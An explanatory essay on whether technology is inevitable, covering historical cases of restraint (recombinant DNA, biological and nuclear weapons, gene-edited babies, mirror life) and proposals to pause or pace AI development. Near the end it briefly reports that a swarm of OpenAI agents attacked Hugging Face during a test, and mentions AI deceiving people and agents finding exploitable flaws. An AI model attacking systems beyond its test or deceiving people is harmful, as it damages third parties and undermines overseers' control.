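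Their other evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

The founders acknowledge the obvious counterexamples, but say that countries were able to restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. Their claim is narrower than the stream metaphor suggests. They think attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", although delay and regulation may be possible. They think AI that fully replaces human workers is such a technology, so they consider it inevitable, and they welcome it.

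Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry and lived in industrial economies where cheap metal was in demand. Their simultaneous invention is good evidence that invention comes quickly in those conditions, but weak evidence about whether a different society would have invented the same things. Simultaneous inventions are also a biased sample, because historians can find records of them but can't count the inventions that nobody made.

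Isolated societies are a better test, and the essay's argument is weaker here. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published the same month, Luke Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long but used no carts on it. Historians often blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas loaded their llamas instead of harnessing them. He may overestimate how useful a handcart is on a mountain path. His other examples don't depend on how useful carts were. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman builders made a concrete whose recipe was then lost for nearly two thousand years.

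So useful inventions don't reliably appear, spread and survive once the ingredients exist. This is less of a problem for Dafoe's mechanism than for the founders' version. The Aztecs managed without carts, cannon and ocean-going ships until they met people who had them, and then their empire fell within about two years. Smallpox and the Aztecs' local enemies did much of the damage, so technology alone doesn't explain the conquest. Even so, the conquest is better evidence for determinism than the fact that the Aztecs and the Spanish both laid out their streets in grids.

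Drago also objects that the founders' claim is unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a technology people gave up must not have been decisive. This is only partly fair, since for cloning the founders gave a reason that anyone could check in advance, which was how long the advantages would take to arrive. But they set no date for full automation, so no delay would prove them wrong.

His point about energy is stronger. The founders concede that people can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, and policy can affect whether substitutes exist. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar cost. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy while it was still uncompetitive, and it now competes on price. If the same is possible elsewhere, then by the founders' own reasoning people could hold back many technologies besides nuclear power. AI may or may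 not be one of them. Drago hopes that if enough talented people start early, they can build AI that assists workers and competes with AI that replaces them, but he has no example yet on the scale of wind or solar power.

Mechanize's essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job. Drago thinks people who believed in inevitability wouldn't need to recruit for it. But the founders can recruit without contradicting themselves, because they say only that full automation is inevitable and that they want it sooner. This means they accept that its timing is open to choice. If full automation would do harm, a company that brings it forward by ten years is responsible for ten years of that harm, even if someone else would have automated the economy later.

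### What belief in inevitability does

People who believe that a technology is coming may act in ways that bring it about. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this through the writing of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 Vinge argued that machines would transform humanity because technology was accelerating. Ten years later he also argued that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines, because they had so much to gain. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to hurry, and hurrying makes the prediction more likely to come true.

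The atomic bomb is an older example. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recalls the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The warning led to the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build a bomb before Germany did. Germany never made a sustained effort, so the pressure came more from fear of a competitor than from a real one. But nobody in Washington could have been sure of that in 1939, so the decision to start the project may still have been reasonable.

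Predictions of inevitability also have a mixed record. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who concluded in 1909 from the doubling rate of coal extraction that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They distinguish people who regard an AI transformation as certain from those, like Bostrom, who regard it as likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. The difference matters for policy because people can try to change a trend. Dotson (2015) treats the belief that some technologies are unavoidable as an obstacle to democratic control. Voters have little reason to debate a technology if they think the debate cannot affect it.

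### The case that people shape technology

Academic specialists mostly reject determinism. They study the social construction, or social shaping, of technology, and their standard example is the bicycle. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker asked why the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s gave way to the low "safety" design. Athletic young men liked the high wheel because it was fast and a little dangerous, while many women and older riders thought it too dangerous to use. Engineers could not judge whether the design was good until people had agreed on what a bicycle was for.

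The air-filled tyre helped settle the early disagreement over bicycle design. Makers first offered it as a way to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists laughed at it until riders using it began to win races. A low bicycle with air tyres then suited both sporting cyclists and other riders, and competing designs faded away. Pinch and Bijker called the early disagreement "interpretive flexibility" and its end "closure".

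Money and power can matter as much as taste in determining which technologies people use. In the 1920s, American firms sold both gas and electric refrigerators. The gas version ran silently and had few parts that could break, but electric refrigerators came to dominate the market. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that this happened because General Electric and other large companies could spend far more on developing and advertising electric models than the makers of gas refrigerators could spend on theirs.

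These studies are convincing about the form a technology takes, but less convincing as replies to Bostrom or Dafoe, because people would have ended up with bicycles and refrigerators whichever designs won. Winner, who had done much to start the argument, later criticized the new theories for a different reason. In an essay from about 2001 that Technology and Society quotes, he granted that they were useful for reconstructing past choices, but found them "distinctly impotent" for matters still undecided.

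### Momentum, and the dilemma of control

The historian Thomas Hughes took a middle position, arguing that society shapes a technical system while it is young and that the system increasingly shapes society as it grows. He called the growing resistance to change "technological momentum". It comes from the money people have invested in buildings and equipment, the careers they have built, and the suppliers, customers and regulations that have developed around the system.

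One of Hughes's cases was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, engineers at BASF learned to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at very high pressure. The war created a huge demand for ammonia, and when it ended the company needed new work for its plants and specialists. It used them to make methanol and then, as part of the combine IG Farben, to make petrol from coal. By the early 1930s this petrol cost much more than imported petrol, but IG Farben had invested too much to abandon it easily. In December 1933 it signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price for the petrol. Hughes thought the momentum of the technology helped to explain the deal. The directors could have refused to sign, but stopping had become much more expensive than it would have been ten years earlier.

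Collingridge's dilemma adds that a technology's harms may become clear only after momentum has built up. One of his examples was lead in petrol. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, a fault in the way fuel burns that wastes power and can damage the engine. Keeping lead out of petrol would have cost very little then. After several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, its makers suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General asked a committee to investigate. The committee found no good reason for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm.

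Sales of leaded petrol resumed, and for decades car makers designed engines that needed high-octane fuel while refiners used lead because it was the cheapest way to provide it. By the 1970s researchers were finding that even fairly low exposure harmed children. Removing the lead meant modifying engines and refineries, and using more crude oil to make the same amount of petrol. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars did not stop until 2021.

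In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson publicly warned that lead from exhausts would slowly poison people in cities. He couldn't prove it, and the companies selling the lead additive had more influence than he did. The dilemma is worst when those who suspect harm don't make the decisions.

Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions easy to correct. For petrol, that would have meant keeping other ways to prevent knocking in commercial use, such as blending in alcohol, which engineers already knew worked. If car makers had built engines that could run on either fuel, drivers in the 1970s could have switched without anyone rebuilding a refinery. Unlike strict versions of the precautionary principle, the remedy does not require proof of safety in advance, so a society could have allowed leaded petrol, watched for harm and changed course.

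But a refiner who keeps two processes running usually has higher costs than a rival who commits to the cheaper one, so strong competition tends to eliminate the options that Collingridge wanted to preserve. Public rules can offset this by making every refiner bear the cost, if the rules cover all the competitors who matter. The remedy also assumes that people will notice the mistake and be able to recover from it. If one error could be catastrophic, they have to avoid it the first time.

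### What remains open to choice

People may be able to choose when a technology arrives, even if someone will eventually invent it. The founders of Mechanize accept this. A delay is worthwhile if people use it to prepare. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he called differential technological development. One can support this without believing that anyone can prevent an invention forever. Drago gives the example of computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why attack tools must come before defence tools.

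People can also influence what form a technology takes, but less so where one form has a large competitive advantage. This is the strongest part of the Mechanize essay. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. If AI without human involvement really is that much more productive, a firm that keeps people involved will be at a disadvantage to any rival that doesn't. Keeping people in charge would then depend on rules that also bind its rivals.

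How people use a technology is usually the most open of the three. Bostrom's conjecture leaves open whether people will use a capability at all. Technology and Society criticises the American senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as a force that acts on people from outside. Yet Sanders also proposed higher taxes on the wealthy and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, both choices about who benefits from AI. A later essay in the same debate, *Human agency at stake*, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

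How much choice there is about advanced AI depends on how large an advantage the first adopters would gain, how soon they would gain it, and whether competitors could make an agreement and check that everyone was keeping it. General arguments can't settle these questions. If a state could gain a decisive lead within months, a rival that refused alone would probably decline and achieve little else. If the gains took decades to spread, as they did with electricity, a country could wait ten years and still catch up.

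## Have societies held back technologies they could have built?

The researchers Matthijs Maas and Katja Grace say there are many useful technologies that people could have built but didn't. Such cases would be hard to find if competition alone decided what gets built. Some of Maas and Grace's examples have more ordinary explanations than restraint, so it helps to look at a few closely.

### Maas's survey

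In online comments about the project, Maas put his collection at "about 160 candidate cases" of delay, restraint or abandonment after development. It includes cases where one party decided alone, several agreed, or outsiders imposed the decision. He rated each case for how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons transfer to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and called these ratings subjective. He also said many cases needed much more investigation, so the number of confirmed cases is surely lower than 160.

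Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog sorts a sample of delayed or unbuilt technologies by cause. Some delays came from oversight or error rather than caution. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle arrived in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. In other cases, people decided against a technology. The Tokugawa shogunate banned firearms for 250 years, and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas thinks that in a few cases the people in charge were genuinely worried about risk, treaties, their country's standing or public pressure.

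He suspects that his list is too short. Cancelled weapons get much less attention than the ones states built, and some proposals left no public record. Even when a record survives, historians may assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

Maas is probably right that there are more cases than anyone has counted, but secrecy also hides failures of restraint. A state that secretly breaks a ban looks like one that is keeping it, so some of the apparent successes may not be real.

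### Grace's case that restraint is ordinary

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people who worry about AI had dismissed slowing it down because they wrongly thought it radical. She reasoned that most possible machines are worthless and nobody builds them. An AI system that would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else would also be worthless, she argued, and no deep economic force is pushing anyone to build it.

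She also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her most striking example is penicillin, which was delayed even though nobody was holding it back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. The delay suggests that economic pressure to develop a technology may be weaker than people assume.

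Grace was answering objections that others had already made. The blogger Scott Alexander had worried that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, and so hand the lead to reckless ones. Grace replied that this assumes an arms race, and she used a simple game to show when the assumption fails:

1. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does, which is an arms race.
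2. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each player 10. If the other player abstains, building has an expected payoff of −1 and abstaining has a payoff of 0, so it is better to abstain.
3. If the other player builds, abstaining has an expected payoff of −10 and building has one of −6, so it is better to build.

With the payoffs in the second version, each player wants to do whatever the other does if the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45% the game is an arms race again, and above 90% neither player should build. Grace made the numbers up, and the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building an AI system, which would bring the 45% threshold down. The game still shows that two governments will race if both think disaster is unlikely, but can both hold back if they think it is fairly likely and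 each expects the other to hold back.

Another critic, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, thought regulation to slow AI would fail because voters and politicians like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempt would turn AI researchers against people who work on safety. Grace's list is a fair answer to the first point, since governments have restricted plenty of research that cures diseases. She replied to the second that many AI researchers share the concern about safety, and that none of them has a moral right to endanger the world.

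### Caution or poor technology?

Maas's most disputed example is the electric car, which had as large a share of the American market as the petrol car in the 1900s. He attributes its decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. A critic found this very hard to believe because batteries were so poor at the time, and pointed out that the energy they store for their weight has risen about fivefold since 1990 alone. Someone else replied that the causes can't be separated, because electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made short trips and did not need cranking by hand. That may be so, but a change in attitudes would not have given the cars a longer range, so the example is weak evidence that societies can turn down a technology that works well.

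AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, uses a stricter test. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which people had a large incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of concerns about harms that would not soon affect them. By October 2023, the group had investigated three cases: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power in some countries, and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has inhibited even the experiments. It also estimates that not using challenge trials for COVID-19 led to between 100,000 and a million deaths.

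These estimates are very rough, but even if the true values were a tenth as large, societies passed up a large incentive to build these technologies. The estimates also suggest that societies have sometimes held back the wrong technologies, and Grace describes the caution in many of her cases as probably excessive.

A second difficulty is that "slowing down" can mean very different things. Grace uses the term for a general fall in funding, for moving researchers from riskier work to safer work, and for halting a category of work until people are confident that it is safe. A funding cut in one country is almost no evidence about whether rival states would keep to a ban. So in each case below, it matters whether the technology was feasible, who wanted it, what stopped it and whether the restraint lasted.

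### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms, and the people who most wanted to use the technique called for a pause in some of the work. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new kinds of resistance to antibiotics.

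The pause lasted about seven months. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) recounts that scientists at the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975 agreed that the research should continue under strict guidelines, which influenced those of the National Institutes of Health. The scientists matched the precautions to the estimated danger, for example by using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and ruled out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules within a few years, when the feared harms had not appeared. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

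Asilomar is a better precedent for control than for restraint, though people often cite it as an example of restraint. Scientists paused their work briefly, worked out precautions and resumed. It helped that they could test the precautions on a small scale, and that hardly any businesses depended on the technique yet.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons were feasible, and several states had programmes. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them. Germ weapons were also cheap, so they would mostly have helped weaker states. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and its armed forces could do without biological ones. This makes Nixon's decision easier to explain, though not worthless.

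The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but set up no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then expanded its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation it founded within about two years of signing. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

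Both superpowers signed the same treaty, and only one is known to have broken it on this scale, so the treaty alone can't explain American restraint. A ban is especially hard to check when a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could prove them wrong.

### Nuclear weapons

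Nobody managed to stop the first states from building nuclear weapons and then many more of them. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. In 1946 the United States offered, under the Baruch Plan, to place dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused to leave the Americans with a monopoly in the meantime. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons scholars have drawn from such episodes, describes the years after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. It also cites a warning that rivals won't consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

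Attempts to stop nuclear weapons spreading to other states went much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine are known or believed to have them. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered. They abandoned most of these, although some that they had only considered must have been easy to give up. South Africa is the clearest case of a state giving up nuclear weapons, because it built six bombs and then dismantled them.

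Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan could probably have built nuclear weapons but chose not to finish, for varying reasons. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, which partly substituted for a bomb and gave Washington a way to press them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, added inspections, which were feasible because making the material for a bomb takes large plants or reactors. The restraint has lasted for more than half a century in most places, but North Korea left the treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006.

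### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos he said he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Hunt reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026) that 70 countries have laws against making heritable changes to human embryos. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from even considering applications for trials. Grace finds this case notable because countries reached much the same position without a treaty, even though the technology might have made them more competitive.

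Embryo editing was feasible, but only in a crude form. The version He Jiankui used cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this can cause large unintended changes, even the loss of a whole chromosome. Demand was also limited, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos screened and choose an unaffected one.

Both conditions are now changing. Two studies made public in 2026 used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA, and found a lower risk of damage to chromosomes. Hunt reported that scientists warned clinical use was still far off, because some embryos carried the edit in only some of their cells and some had changes elsewhere in their DNA. Screening, meanwhile, doesn't work for everyone. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a couple who went through several rounds of IVF to avoid passing on a mutation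 that causes bowel cancer. They obtained one healthy embryo and lost the pregnancy. They have now invested in Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban.

Cathy Tie founded Origin after her previous embryo-editing company closed in March 2026 over what she called "co-founder conflict", according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Preventive, a San Francisco company, is pursuing similar work. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she feared clinics would open wherever the rules were loosest.

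No other scientist is known to have produced a gene-edited baby since He Jiankui's announcement, so the restraint has held for about eight years. But many people supported it because editing was unsafe, and that reason will weaken as the technique improves, while people who oppose designer babies in principle will still object. So far, both groups have been able to support the same ban without settling their differences.

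### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things mostly use one form of each. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, viruses and most antibiotics work by fitting the shapes of ordinary molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism. Its lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a major government grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. Several other signatories had also seen making a mirror organism as a long-term goal. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the signatories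 do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

Governments and international bodies then began to respond. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails "well before mirror life becomes possible", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. On 20 July the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It mentions them only in a footnote, and acknowledges in another that stopping privately funded work would need new legislation. It only encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt equivalent oversight, but warns that failing to do so may affect their future funding. No binding global ban exists, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* noted after scientists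 met in Singapore in late September.

It is too early to call this a success, because nobody can yet build a mirror organism. In 2024 the scientists estimated that the ability was at least a decade away. Restraint is easy when the technology is this far off, especially as mirror life itself has hardly any practical use. The useful products are mirror molecules, which can make longer-lasting drugs because the body can't easily break them down, and a ban on mirror organisms would not have to cover them.

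Scientists disagree about where a ban on work towards mirror cells should begin. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' summary of a workshop, reports that one participant suggested stopping before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would let a cell produce mirror proteins. Another thought it was too early to identify any measures for reducing the risk. Participants also disagreed about how dangerous mirror cells would be, and experiments can't fully settle that unless someone creates one.

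Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, think some scientists may still try to create mirror life because they doubt it is dangerous, think they can contain it, or want a weapon. They say some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. They want governments to act before the first mirror organism exists, because containing it afterwards may be impossible. They also urge the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it, which makes sense only if a mirror organism would be useless to whoever built it first.

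### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems when he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He worried most about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because they might produce things that copy themselves and because small groups could use them without the large facilities that nuclear weapons require. Although he had spent his career building computers, he wanted researchers to give up certain lines of work.

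The essay set off a wide debate, but no government or scientific field adopted relinquishment as a policy. The United States was starting a national nanotechnology programme that same year, and Congress wrote it into law in 2003. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimism had helped to provoke the essay, accepted relinquishment only for narrow categories, such as machines that could reproduce in the wild. In 2005 he and Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus had been extremely foolish, but the genome is still public. Joy hadn't turned against technology. He joined a venture capital firm, where he worked on investments in clean energy and defences against pandemics.

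AI Impacts lists nanotechnology among its plausible cases of resisted temptation, but has not investigated the case. The self-copying machines that Joy feared have not appeared, most likely because nobody knows how to make them.

The mirror-life scientists have got further than Joy did with what amounts to relinquishment. They asked that nobody make one particular organism, and they included people who could have made it. Joy named whole fields and wanted to give up only parts of them, but he never said exactly which experiments should stop.

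### What AI has and lacks

The table compares the cases on four conditions that seem to make restraint easier. The entries are judgements, and some were hard to decide.

| Case | Few capable groups? | Can others see a breach? | Weak demand? | Substitutes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes, at first | Usually, once scientists published | No | Few |
| Biological weapons | Fewer then than now | Poorly | Among many armed forces | Other weapons |
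| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Fairly well | In some states | An ally's protection |
| Gene-edited babies | No | Often only after a birth | So far | Embryo screening, for most couples |
| Mirror life | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mirror molecules |
| Advanced AI | At the frontier, for now | Large data centres, but not software | No | Narrower AI, perhaps |

No single condition seems necessary for restraint. Many laboratories can edit embryos, yet the ban has mostly held. Scientists paused recombinant DNA work despite great demand, though only for months. Strong demand seems to shorten restraint or turn it into rules for going ahead, but five cases can't establish that, particularly when people remember them because they were unusual.

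AI differs from mirror life most in how strong the demand for it is. Maas observes that societies found it easier to hold back a technology when it needed years of work with no profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions absent or weaker in AI. A company can sell each new model while it works on the next, so stopping means giving up income now as well as a possible breakthrough later.

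A May 2026 opinion article in Mint gives five reasons why the mirror-life pause has held: scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the field, the community was small, no state had staked its position on winning, and the pioneers could be persuaded to stop. The article says that AI meets none of these conditions. That is about right for money and rivalry between states, but too sweeping for the other three. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, have urged caution, and several companies paused parts of their work later in 2026. The article also claims that the mirror-life pause needed all five conditions at once, which nobody can know from one case.

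AI does share some of the conditions that made nuclear restraint possible. Training the most capable models takes many specialised chips, most of which are in American data centres. But *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that companies are racing to automate AI research itself, which could make the research much harder to restrict. Nobody knows how far chips can spread before governments can no longer restrain AI development.

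Inspectors also need to find a breach early enough for other countries to respond. A country that discovers a rival's secret bomb programme may have years to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause between two AI powers would hold only while each still had time to answer a secret advance by the other. If one could gain a decisive lead before the other could notice and catch up, both would have reason to cheat first, even if they had sincerely agreed to stop.

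## What do proposals to slow or stop AI ask for?

Proposals to slow AI differ in what they would restrain, for how long, who would decide, and what would end the restraint, though people call almost all of them a "pause". One group wanted companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Another wants to outlaw a kind of AI that nobody has built. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter that would not restrain anyone.

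### From a six-month pause to a speed limit

In a March 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2023), the signatories called for a six-month pause, limited to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check. They also wanted governments to create new regulators, track large stocks of computing power and make companies liable for harm. If the companies would not agree to pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to force them to. The major laboratories did not pause, and no government required them to.

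Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying the models of the time would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. Those models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any serious extent. He has a point about research, but people could have worked on regulators, liability rules and a way to track computing power without a stronger model. More than three years later, Amodei signed a letter stating that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of AI.

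The Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The ban would last until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories.

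The statement leaves open who would declare a consensus or measure public support, and at what point in a model's development the ban would apply. Before training a model, a company can't be sure how capable the model will be, so an enforceable ban would have to limit something else, such as the computing power used for training. Ordinary chatbots and AI for drug discovery would probably stay legal, depending on where lawmakers set the limit.

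*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter that Amodei signed, came from inside the industry. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later put the number at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building new AI, but they left open whether governments should use those tools to slow it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they did not call for a stop or a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the letter the same way in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, though he would go somewhat further.

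Amodei went further in September, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
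2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he didn't specify how fast would be too fast.

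Amodei made a more definite proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

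A fixed wait matters more as AI development gets faster. If building a model takes 300 days, a 60-day wait adds a fifth to the length of each generation. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would triple it. Even if building took no time, a 60-day wait would limit developers to about six generations a year and a 90-day wait to about four, but a 14-day wait would allow 26. Companies could keep using older models during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

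Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

| Proposal | What it would restrain | For how long | Who decides | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
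| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | The end of the period, with safety rules ready by then |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Not stated, but presumably governments | Scientific consensus and public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not stated | Governments, through an international effort | Not stated |
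| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Training of stronger models, and use of new ones to build successors | Perhaps 60 to 90 days per model, plus time to meet safety thresholds | Companies at first, then Congress and a regulator | The end of the wait, and evidence that the model is safe enough |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and other advanced AI for now | Permanently for superintelligence | Congress | Repeal for superintelligence, federal rules for the rest |

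### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as the speed. In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This doesn't always favour slowing AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that superintelligence might help people handle the dangers of advanced nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would do little about those of superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology arrives first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence arrives first, the chance is 80%. On these numbers, people should delay nanotechnology. But more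 time might also make superintelligence safer, and then the best order depends on how much safer.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a similar idea in *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay responding to the debate that Marc Andreessen's manifesto had started. He called it "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. He favoured vaccines, air filtering, secure software and tools for judging what is true online, because they make defence easier without putting a central authority in charge.

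In January 2025 Buterin also proposed an emergency restraint that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would need weekly approvals from three international bodies to keep running. The approvals would cover every chip or none, so nobody could shut down only one company's chips.

Technologies are hard to sort this way when attack and defence depend on the same ability. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, while testing the security of its research systems, had found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's developers then released corrected versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An attacker with similar agents could have used the flaw to run code on other people's servers. Whether such agents help defenders depends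 largely on who gets them first.

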